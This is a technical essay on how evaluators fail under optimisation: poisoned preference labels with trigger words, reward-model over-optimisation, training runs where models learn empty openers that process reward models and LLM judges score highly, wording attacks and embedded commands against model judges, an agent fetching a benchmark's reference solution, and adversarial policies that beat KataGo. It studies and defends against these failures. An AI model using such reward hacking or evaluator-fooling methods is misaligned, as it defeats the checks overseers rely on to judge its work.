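Using several annotators per comparison attacks the problem at its source. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. Suppose that 5% of annotators are malicious and three randomly chosen people rank each pair. The chance that at least two of them are malicious is

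3(0.05)²(0.95) + (0.05)³ ≈ 0.7%.

The attacker could still write prompts containing the secret word, but honest people would label nearly all of them, so the reward model would learn to ignore the word. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, these prompts would now have independent sources.

Taking the majority vote of three annotators protects close comparisons much less than clear ones. If honest annotators are each right 95% of the time, one malicious vote among the three lowers the chance of a correct majority from 99% to 90%. If they are right 60% of the time, as they might be on the comparisons RankPoison selects, the chance falls from 65% to 36%. Extra annotators also multiply the cost of labelling.

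Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, fail if all the models learned from the same poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr's trigger broke reward models of both sizes, and every trigger they tried had much the same effect, so varying the size of the models would add little protection. A better design divides the annotators into, say, five groups, trains one reward model on each group's labels, and uses the median score. If the attackers are confined to two groups, the median always lies within the range of the honest scores. But each model learns from only a fifth of the data, and the attackers must be few enough to leave most groups clean. With 20 annotators per group and 5% of them malicious, about 64% of groups would contain at least one malicious annotator. A company that collects ratings from anonymous chatbot users can't rely on the groups being separate, because one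 person can open an account in every group.

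## Optimising against a flawed evaluator

An evaluator can defeat a correct goal even if nobody has poisoned its training data. Every evaluator makes some mistakes, and a system that searches for the highest score tends to find them. The damage depends less on the average error than on where the large errors are.

### What an error bound guarantees

In the notation of the first section, the system picks the action â with the highest estimated worth Û. Let a* be the action with the highest true worth U, and suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than e. Then

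U(â) ≥ Û(â) − e ≥ Û(a*) − e ≥ U(a*) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because the system scored â at least as high as a*. So â is worth at most 2e less than a*, however many candidates the system compares. If a judge's estimate of each printer's value is off by at most $20, the agent will choose a printer worth at most $40 less than the best one.

An evaluator with a small average error can still mislead a system that picks the highest-scoring candidate. Suppose 1,000 candidates have true worths between 0 and 100, and an evaluator scores 999 of them perfectly but overrates one worthless candidate by 1,000 points. The average error is one point. A system that picked a candidate at random would choose the overrated one 0.1% of the time, but a system that scores all 1,000 and picks the highest will choose it every time.

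Developers of learned evaluators are usually in this second position. They can estimate the average error from a test set, but they have no practical way to establish e for every output a model might write.

### A hundred attempts

Some evaluators, such as software tests, only accept or reject outputs. An accepted error is an output that passes the evaluator but fails the intended task. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are correct, 2% are accepted errors, and the evaluator rejects the other 97%. The evaluator then judges 98% of outputs correctly. If the system samples N outputs and returns one that passed, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97^N.

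| Samples | Returns an accepted output | Returns a correct output | Returns an accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| 100 | 95.2% | 31.7% | 63.5% |

Two thirds of the accepted outputs are wrong at every N, so extra sampling produces many more correct answers but adds two wrong ones for each. That may be worthwhile if a person checks each answer, but probably not if the system acts on it. A developer who tracked only the acceptance rate would see it rise from 3% to 95% and might conclude that the system had become reliable.

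### When the evaluator gives a score

With graded scores, the share of bad outputs can also grow as N rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimised against one reward model, the proxy, and used another, the "gold" model, as the standard of true quality. With enough optimisation, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell. The KL penalty described in the last section raised the proxy score that training could reach at a given distance from the original model, but it did not measurably raise the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the scaling law to include the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and their formula fitted the results closely.

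Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show which part of the score range matters. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at score quantile u, so that Q(0.99) describes outputs that outscore 99% of the others. The expected quality of the best of N is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

The factor N·u^(N−1) puts nearly all the weight close to u = 1 when N is large. At N = 64, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores. A flaw confined to that 1% could spoil about half of the system's choices while hardly changing the evaluator's average accuracy.

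Whether quality falls among the highest-scoring outputs depends on how common very large errors are. An extreme score means that the output is excellent, that the error is huge, or both. If errors follow a normal distribution, huge ones are so rare that an extreme score usually reflects some true quality, and selecting for higher scores keeps improving quality. If errors have a heavy tail, a huge error is almost as likely for a bad output as for a good one, so an extreme score is weak evidence of quality and V(N) eventually drops back to the quality of a random pick. It can fall below that if the evaluator makes its largest errors on bad outputs.

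Gui and colleagues also examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. On four of the tasks, the answers that each model scored in the top eighth were at least as accurate as the average answer. On the fifth, a programming benchmark, six models failed this test. With three of the six, accuracy fell as soon as there were two candidates to choose from, and by N = 32 it had dropped by between 8 and 17 percentage points. With a fourth, accuracy was highest at N = 2 and had dropped by 6 points by N = 32.

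Over-optimisation sometimes occurs with a few dozen samples, but it is far from universal. These results can't be extended to much larger N, because a flaw in the top 0.1% of scores affects only about 3% of choices at N = 32 but most choices at N = 1,000.

### Scoring each step of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, so that a system can drop a bad attempt early or steer a tree search. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three open process reward models for mathematics. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which estimate the chance that a solution will succeed. They score a whole solution by the estimate after its last step. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first mistake and scores a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step.

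In the first test, the researchers edited solutions and compared the scores the two larger models gave them before and after. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier nearly always changed the score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, as it should. The table gives the average change in score after edits that made the solution wrong or unrelated to the question, or that removed the question.

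| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Attach the solution to a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Neither model caught everything. The result for mismatched questions is uncertain because these averages conflict with another passage in the paper, where Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalised such questions and Qwen mostly did not.

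The second test simulated an attacker who has the evaluator's weights. The researchers searched for a string of up to 100 tokens that raised the scores of eight flawed solutions, then added the same string to eight solutions of new problems. The average score from Skywork 1.5B tripled, from 0.305 to 0.924. The strings that worked consisted largely of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". Skywork 7B's score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Qwen's score didn't rise because raising the score of one step doesn't raise the score of the worst step. Although the test used only eight solutions, the difference between the models is large.

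In the third test, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on competition problems, using the evaluator's score as the only reward. They did not deliberately attack the evaluator. With Skywork 1.5B as the evaluator, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so an evaluator that looks for mistakes finds nothing to penalise. Tiwari and colleagues summarise the runs as scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, although only the Qwen run clearly passed 0.9.

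Qwen withstood a deliberate attack on its scores but failed completely as a training signal. A developer who had run only the attack test would have chosen the wrong evaluator for training.

Training on Skywork's scores raised the average score of the model's solutions to new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When GPT-4o rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but the model's low accuracy suggests that much of it didn't come from better reasoning either.

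The small model could hardly solve any of these problems before training, so there were few correct solutions to reinforce. The same evaluators might do less damage to a model that is often right. However, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar collapse with a much larger evaluator, a 72-billion-parameter judge that compared each answer with a correct reference answer. The model being trained learned to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge consistently rewarded them.

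The rule for combining step scores matters as much as the scores themselves. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, give a simple formula for padding. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and an attacker appends m steps with an average score of ū, the average changes by

m/(k + m) · (ū − r̄).

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.7 and the minimum is 0.1. Adding four confident "checking" steps that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.825 but leaves the minimum at 0.1.

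Shihab and Afrin took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and added material to raise the score. When they averaged the Qwen model's step scores, they found a wrong version that outscored the correct one for 16.8% of 107 problems, and the largest rise was 0.294. When they used the lowest step score instead, only one attack worked. On harder problems, 19 attacks succeeded against the lowest score, though none raised it by more than 0.020. Using the lowest score is therefore a good defence against padding, but in Tiwari and colleagues' training run, an answer with nothing in it received full marks under this method.

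### Training on a verifier's mistakes

Repeated sampling leaves the mix of accepted outputs unchanged, whereas training can shift it towards errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Let p be the probability that an answer passes and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. Training raises p and makes no distinction between the two kinds of passing answer. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward improves by half, but the probability of a correct answer, p(1 − q), falls from 0.30 to 0.18. At any moment, correctness is falling while reward rises if

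p · q̇ > (1 − q) · ṗ,

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost because the mix is getting worse, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass.

To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues give each group of answers a direction in the space of the model's parameters, the one that increases the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Write s_G for correct answers, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected answers. The share of errors grows exactly when

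(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term measures leakage. A change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may make accepted errors more likely still. For example, if the check covers only the end of an answer, learning to get the ending right may help careless answers most. Leakage can also be negative, which slows the growth of errors. The second term is never negative and is proportional to q, because accepted errors that are already common contribute more to each training update, so errors can reinforce their own growth. In a simulation, correctness rose throughout when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell from the start when q started at 50%.

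The researchers then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits of each answer, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that passed the check and 40% answers that failed it. After 20 rounds of training on the check, 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts passed, and 2.2% were correct.

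Moya and colleagues prove that this can't be detected from the training record alone. Every accepted answer is right for a user who cares only about the last two digits, but many are wrong for a user who cares about all of them. The prompts, answers, rewards and gradients are the same in both cases, so an alarm computed from them must go off equally often. Similarly, no adjustment to training based on that record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers, because an adjustment that helps one user could hurt another whose right and wrong answers are swapped. The no-free-lunch theorem in the last section has the same structure.

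The proof shows only that a developer needs information about correctness from outside the record. Developers usually have some, because they know more about the task than the check captures. Anyone who read a few dozen answers would also bring such information, and would notice that the model was copying the hint.

An audit provides this information by establishing whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues' method computes the change to the model that would most reduce the audited errors, then removes the part of that change that would affect how fast p rises. The remaining change moves probability from accepted errors to correct answers without slowing the growth in acceptance. In tests, 97.2% of answers were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% were correct when a random quarter were audited.

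Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was enough here partly because there was one obvious way to cheat, so any sample showed it. Random audits would probably miss an error that appears in one answer in 10,000. The analysis assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer and that the auditors are always right.

### More candidates for robots and software agents

Two studies from November 2026 tested best-of-N selection on multi-step tasks. The study of robots found that extra candidates sometimes made results worse, and the study of software agents found almost none of the cheating it looked for.

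In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm choose among up to 75 candidate movements. A physics simulator predicted the outcome of each movement and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers introduced errors into these predictions, either by adding noise to the positions of objects or by making the predicted arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

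| Tasks | Prediction error | Candidates | Safe completion | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases | None | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 cases | All three kinds, pooled | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Working near people | Arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
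| Placing a banana | Arm too unresponsive | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Across all 60 cases, choosing among 75 candidates with a faulty simulator was still slightly better on average than taking the first one. The simulator's errors removed about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the gain in safety. Khattar and colleagues picked the other examples because they showed strong effects, and the soda and banana figures come from only ten runs each, so these examples show that harm is possible but not that it is typical.

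A safety filter would not have removed the problem. In one analysis, a filter rejected every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe, and the system chose the best of the rest. It still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 decisions with 75, because more candidates gave it more chances to find a dangerous movement that the simulator predicted to be safe.

In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposed 4 or 8 actions at each turn of a command-line task, and a second, more capable language model picked one. The share of tasks completed rose from 47.5% to 55.2% for a weaker agent with 8 candidates, and from 73.3% to 76.7% for a stronger one. Another model then checked all 2,300 successful attempts for cheating, such as editing the tests or downloading the solution, and found 17 cases.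 The cheating rate was 0.9% without selection and 0.7% with it, and there were fewer cases with 8 candidates than with 4.

In one of the 17, the selector itself picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code, on the grounds that the expected answer was probably there. On later turns it kept choosing actions that led to the reference solution. The selector chose this kind of shortcut once in 1,870 successful attempts with selection, but rewarding progress alone does not discourage it.

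The two results are compatible. Bhandari and colleagues used a strong selector and at most 8 candidates, so the selector's choices rarely came from the extreme top of the range. Khattar and colleagues put errors into the evaluator and used up to 75 candidates. Neither study included an attacker who wrote candidates to suit the evaluator, and neither trained the model that produced the candidates.

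### Attacks on model judges

An attacker who can write or edit a candidate can look for the judge's mistakes deliberately, rather than wait for the system to find them by chance. In the first section, the seller of printer B needed a little more than 60 extra points from a model judge. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) tests how far wording alone can raise a score. Its program rewrites an answer in one of eight ways that keep its meaning, such as changing its length or tone, and checks the judge's new score. It learns which kinds of edit work for which kinds of answer and builds on the best versions. With 25 interactions and no access to the judge's weights, it raised the score in more than 65% of cases, typically by one or two points on a nine-point scale.

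Any increase in a judge's score counted as a success, so if scores vary between readings, a few successes could be luck. Gains of one or two points are harder to dismiss, since they would often change which of two similar products comes first. Each judge had its own weaknesses, and edits that fooled one did not transfer well to another. A seller would need repeated access to the judge that the shopping agent uses, or to a copy of it.

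Judges also read text that may contain instructions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates attacks that command the judge to give a certain verdict from attacks that work through the content. As with false documents, a filter that looks for commands misses the content attacks. The suggested defence against those is to compare the verdicts of several different models. Yang and colleagues' finding that weaknesses differ between judges supports this defence, at least until an attacker optimises against all the models together.

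Small design choices can affect a judge's robustness more than the choice of model. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes tests of 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 judges. Changing only the judge's prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Of the two most effective defences, breaking the input into tokens in an unusual way made the judge worse at its ordinary work, and checking each input with another language model was expensive.

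### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Evaluators tend to be least reliable on outputs unlike those they learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It predicts badly on unusual ones, and the system selects the answer with the highest

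r̂(x, y) − λ · (prediction error),

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model at its best N and at N = 512. The researchers trained the predictor only on school mathematics.

| Selection by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
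| Score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics and less of it on the other two. But choosing the most typical answer, without any reward score, did nearly as well on school mathematics and better on the others. The reward model was evidently so weak that ignoring it was a good strategy, so these results are less informative about whether the penalty would help a strong evaluator. An attacker could also evade the penalty by writing a wrong answer in an ordinary style.

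### Choosing less sharply or stopping earlier

Another option is to rely less on the single highest score. Khattar and colleagues drew a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(βR̂/σ), where R̂ is the candidate's score and σ adjusts for how widely scores vary. When β is very large, this method always picks the top candidate, and when β = 0, it ignores the scores. With 75 candidates and a simulated arm that was too unresponsive, an intermediate β raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. With position noise, the gain was about one percentage point. No single β was best for every kind of error, so an operator would have to know roughly what was wrong with the evaluator to choose a good value.

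A developer can also limit N. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to check whether the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and chose a smaller N if it was. They then measured the effect on the other half. For the six failing combinations of task and reward model, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points over N = 32. A version of the random selection described above did equally well. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help about as well as the new measure did. The method needs answers already marked as right or wrong, and it can't justify any N larger than the number of answers tested.

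### Training the evaluator on attacks

Evaluators can also learn from the outputs that fool them. After the collapse described above, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* retrained its judges on empty openers labelled as wrong, and the new judges almost never accepted such openers.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) automates the search for such examples. One model is rewarded for turning a correct step into a wrong one that the evaluator accepts, and the evaluator for classifying steps correctly. As the first model produces subtler errors, the evaluator trains on harder examples. Other models guided by the resulting evaluator were more accurate than with the best alternative, by an average of 3.4 points overall and 5.3 points on unfamiliar kinds of problem. These gains are good evidence that the evaluator is better in ordinary use, but only indirect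 evidence that it resists attack, because the solvers in these tests weren't designed to fool it.

After Shihab and Afrin retrained their evaluator and attacked it again, the share of problems with a successful attack fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. The worst attack's effect on the score fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. All the successful attacks used for retraining were of one type, a wrong answer followed by false checking, so the study doesn't show whether the retraining protects against other types.

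Fixing most known weaknesses provably doesn't limit the severity of the worst remaining one, because a single unfixed weakness may be the most severe. In an artificial example with 576 types of attack, repairing 96% of the types left a weakness with 62% of the original maximum severity. A bound on the worst case requires every possible attack to be close to one that the developer has tested. If every possible attack is within r of a tested one, severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no tested attack raises the score by more than ε, then no attack can raise it by more than ε + L·r.

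This would be the same kind of guarantee as the 2e bound, but nobody knows L or r for ordinary language. When Shihab and Afrin put rough estimates into the formula for the Qwen model, the limit was 0.48 unless they had tested all 25 types of attack in their grid. The largest rise they found was 0.294.

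## Go programs that search with a wrong value estimate

The board game Go is useful for studying a faulty evaluator because it rules out most other explanations for failure. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, so the objective is exact. A Go program has access to the whole board and the rules, and it can make any legal move. If a very strong program loses to a very weak opponent, the fault must lie in which moves it searches or how it scores them.

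KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, plays much better than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beats KataGo in most games but loses to amateurs.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. The program then runs Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step that adds a position counts as a visit. Starting from the current board, the search repeatedly follows the move c with the highest

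V̄(c) + α · P(c) · √(n − 1) / (1 + n_c).

V̄(c) is the average of the network's values for all the positions explored after c, and P(c) is the policy's probability for c. The search has explored n positions from this point in the tree, n_c of them after c, and α sets how strongly it favours moves it has explored little. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and follows the move with the lowest result. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the new value changes the averages for all the moves that led there. KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

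In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes how KataGo learns. The network plays better with search than alone, so KataGo plays games against itself using search, and the network learns to predict those stronger moves. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger.

Reading ahead corrects a mistake if it leads to positions that the network evaluates correctly. It helps much less if the network makes the same mistake about nearly every position the search reaches. If 10,000 values have independent errors of about 0.1, their average is off by only about 0.001. But if all 10,000 are 0.9 too high for the same reason, their average is also 0.9 too high.

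Suppose KataGo can defend a threatened group of stones, which wins, or play elsewhere, which loses. The network doesn't detect the threat, so it gives a value of 0.97 to positions after the defence and 0.99 to positions after the other move. The search explores 4,000 positions after the other move, and in 40 of them the opponent has captured the group and the value is 0. The average is still 0.99 × 3,960/4,000 ≈ 0.98, so KataGo doesn't defend. With more visits, the search would keep returning to the capture, because it favours the opponent's best moves, and the average would fall. But it has to find the capture first, and both the policy and the values may direct it elsewhere.

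### Training an opponent against a fixed program

Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access. Their adversary played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In its search, the adversary used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would.

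The adversary began with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program. The researchers therefore first trained it against weak early versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough. Once it could beat the latest network, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing, which let the adversary end the game while it was ahead on points. KataGo, playing without search, estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but won only 1.2% of those games. Training this adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early. The adversary lost every game against the new version, so the researchers trained another, which exploited a different weakness.

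### The cyclic group

A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it (the group's liberties). The second adversary places a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. A human would notice the danger and could save the ring by capturing the small group inside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

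| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

In the first two rows, KataGo used the rule against early passing. When KataGo played without the rule, the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, so the rule did not cause the weakness. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance.

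The adversary plays badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and a public version that played more than 2,300 games online ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Training the adversary took up to 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, enough to raise the suspicion that the researchers had found a more efficient way to train a strong player, but a strong player would not lose to novices.

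The attack also works on other programs, though less often. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, even though it was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program run by someone else. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since beaten several more programs this way, including the closed-source FineArt. An attacker can therefore learn the weakness from an open program and use it against one they cannot copy.

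### What more search repaired

Wang and colleagues tested whether more search would help KataGo detect the trap. They took ten positions from games it had lost at 1,600 visits, each its last chance to win. At 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten.

Those games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which trained only against KataGo using at most 256 visits. The fully trained version set harder traps. The researchers took five positions from games it had won against KataGo at a million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits on each. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

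The adversary had apparently learned to make its threats take longer to play out. In a sample of 25 wins by the earlier version, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 wins by the final version against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4. The two-move difference is large because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move.

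More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but it requires extra computation on every move. The adversary used only 600 visits throughout, and giving it more did not help.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one.

Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its training games from the kind of cyclic positions used in the attack, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against it, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, which had received more than twice as much of this training.

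The researchers ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo until it could beat the current adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

**A vision transformer.** KataGo's network was mostly convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points. This might make it hard for the network to follow a large ring around the board. The researchers trained a new program with a transformer, which lets every point exchange information with every other point in each layer.

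The table shows how often each new adversary won at different levels of search by the defended program. The last column gives the adversary's total training compute as a share of the defended program's.

| Defence and new attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023: gift attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023: cyclic attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
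| Attack positions, May 2024: cyclic attack with a larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds: the last adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds: separate adversary, starting from an early non-cyclic version | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine rounds: separate adversary, starting from the original cyclic one | 91% | – | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer: cyclic attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

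In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would then need to capture one back, but the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo does this even though its network receives an input marking the moves that this rule forbids. In February 2024, Wu added examples of the gift attack and the December cyclic attack to KataGo's training. The next variant of the cyclic attack still won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

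The nine rounds had a similar result. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat all earlier adversaries. The next adversary then won with a slightly different ring, often by changing the shape of the small group inside. Humans find these variants about equally easy to defend against. The training also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go, and the original network beat the final version in 66% of games at 4,096 visits each.

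The nine rounds did increase the computing needed for an attack. The percentages in the table partly obscure this because they compare each adversary with all the computing needed to train a superhuman program. The defence added only about 6,600 days of computing on one V100 GPU to the original network's 21,700. The adversary in the table that needed the least computing took 1,401 days, which is 5% of the total but 21% of what the defence added, and it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The last adversary in the series did much better against deep search, but it took 7,337 days, including all the earlier rounds, which is more than the defence added.

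The 467% for the transformer, by contrast, makes the attack look harder than it was. The transformer program trained for only 563 days, and most of the adversary's 2,632 days went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting the adversary to the transformer took about 400 more. Even without adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, which is good evidence that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. But the transformer was small and reached top human strength only with about 32,768 visits, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

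### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu's best guess is that the network learns a shortcut for counting liberties. In a forum post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, he suggests that it roughly moves along a group in every direction, adding up liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network would count the same liberties several times. The shortcut gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of positions from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method.

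Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, since a program that only plays itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. They trained two 19×19 networks, one of them purely convolutional, on a million human games instead of self-play. Starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of 720 games. That network had the same weakness without self-play, which fits better with rings being rare in both human and self-play games.

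Ju and colleagues' second network alternated convolutional and transformer layers and lost 24% of the games. That is a large improvement, but they did not train a new adversary against it. Added training had also stopped the original adversary from beating KataGo, but new adversaries then beat it.

In the summer of 2026, KataGo released a new transformer network. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* describes it as much stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published results from a new adversary trained against it, and greater strength did not make earlier versions safe. In the Go Magic interview, Wu calls the research problem "still unsolved". KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he expects it to keep failing in rare combinations of ring size, liberties and neighbouring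 groups.

Defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, so Tseng and colleagues see some hope that training on a large enough collection of attacks would eventually protect against the rest. In their nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. More efficient search methods could help, such as MADRID, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as finding situations that defeat a multi-agent policy without training an adversary. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while it is under attack.

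### What carries over to other systems

The adversary steered games towards positions that exposed an existing fault in KataGo's network, without tampering with the network or poisoning its training data. A signature check on the weights would therefore have passed, and an audit of the training data would have found no malicious examples. The attack needed a fixed evaluator, a copy to practise on and enough influence over the evaluator's inputs.

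Other attackers may have less access and control than the Go adversary did. It played about a million training games, which a service could make impractical by limiting queries, unless the attacker can copy a similar program and train against that. A Go opponent places half the stones, while a seller usually controls only one product page among several. But a Go opponent can only make legal moves, and someone writing text has far more freedom. The win rates therefore can't be used to estimate the risk to a shopping agent. They do show that an evaluator can be superhuman on average and still have faults that a weak opponent, trained with relatively little compute, can exploit reliably.

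How much harm a wrong estimate does in another kind of planner depends on whether the search replaces it with a real outcome before choosing. A route planner using the standard A* algorithm ranks each junction by

f = g + h,

where g is the known cost of reaching the junction and h is an estimate, called a heuristic, of the cost from there to the destination. A* returns a route only when its full, known cost is no higher than the f of any junction still waiting.

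Suppose the best route costs 10 and passes through a junction with g = 4 and a true remaining cost of 6. If an attacker raises h there to 9, f becomes 13, and the planner returns another route that costs 12. If the attacker instead lowers h along the worse route, the planner explores that route first, computes its cost as 12, and then finds the route that costs 10. Underestimates therefore only slow the search. If h never overestimates by more than e, the chosen route costs at most e more than the best one, because until the search ends, the queue always contains a junction on the best route whose f is at most that route's cost plus e.

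KataGo has no comparable protection, because it usually has to choose a move long before its search reaches the end of the game. AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, is closer to the route planner. Bad constructions from its language model may keep the system from finding a proof, but they can't make a sound engine accept a false one.

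## How component failures combine and what assurance carries over

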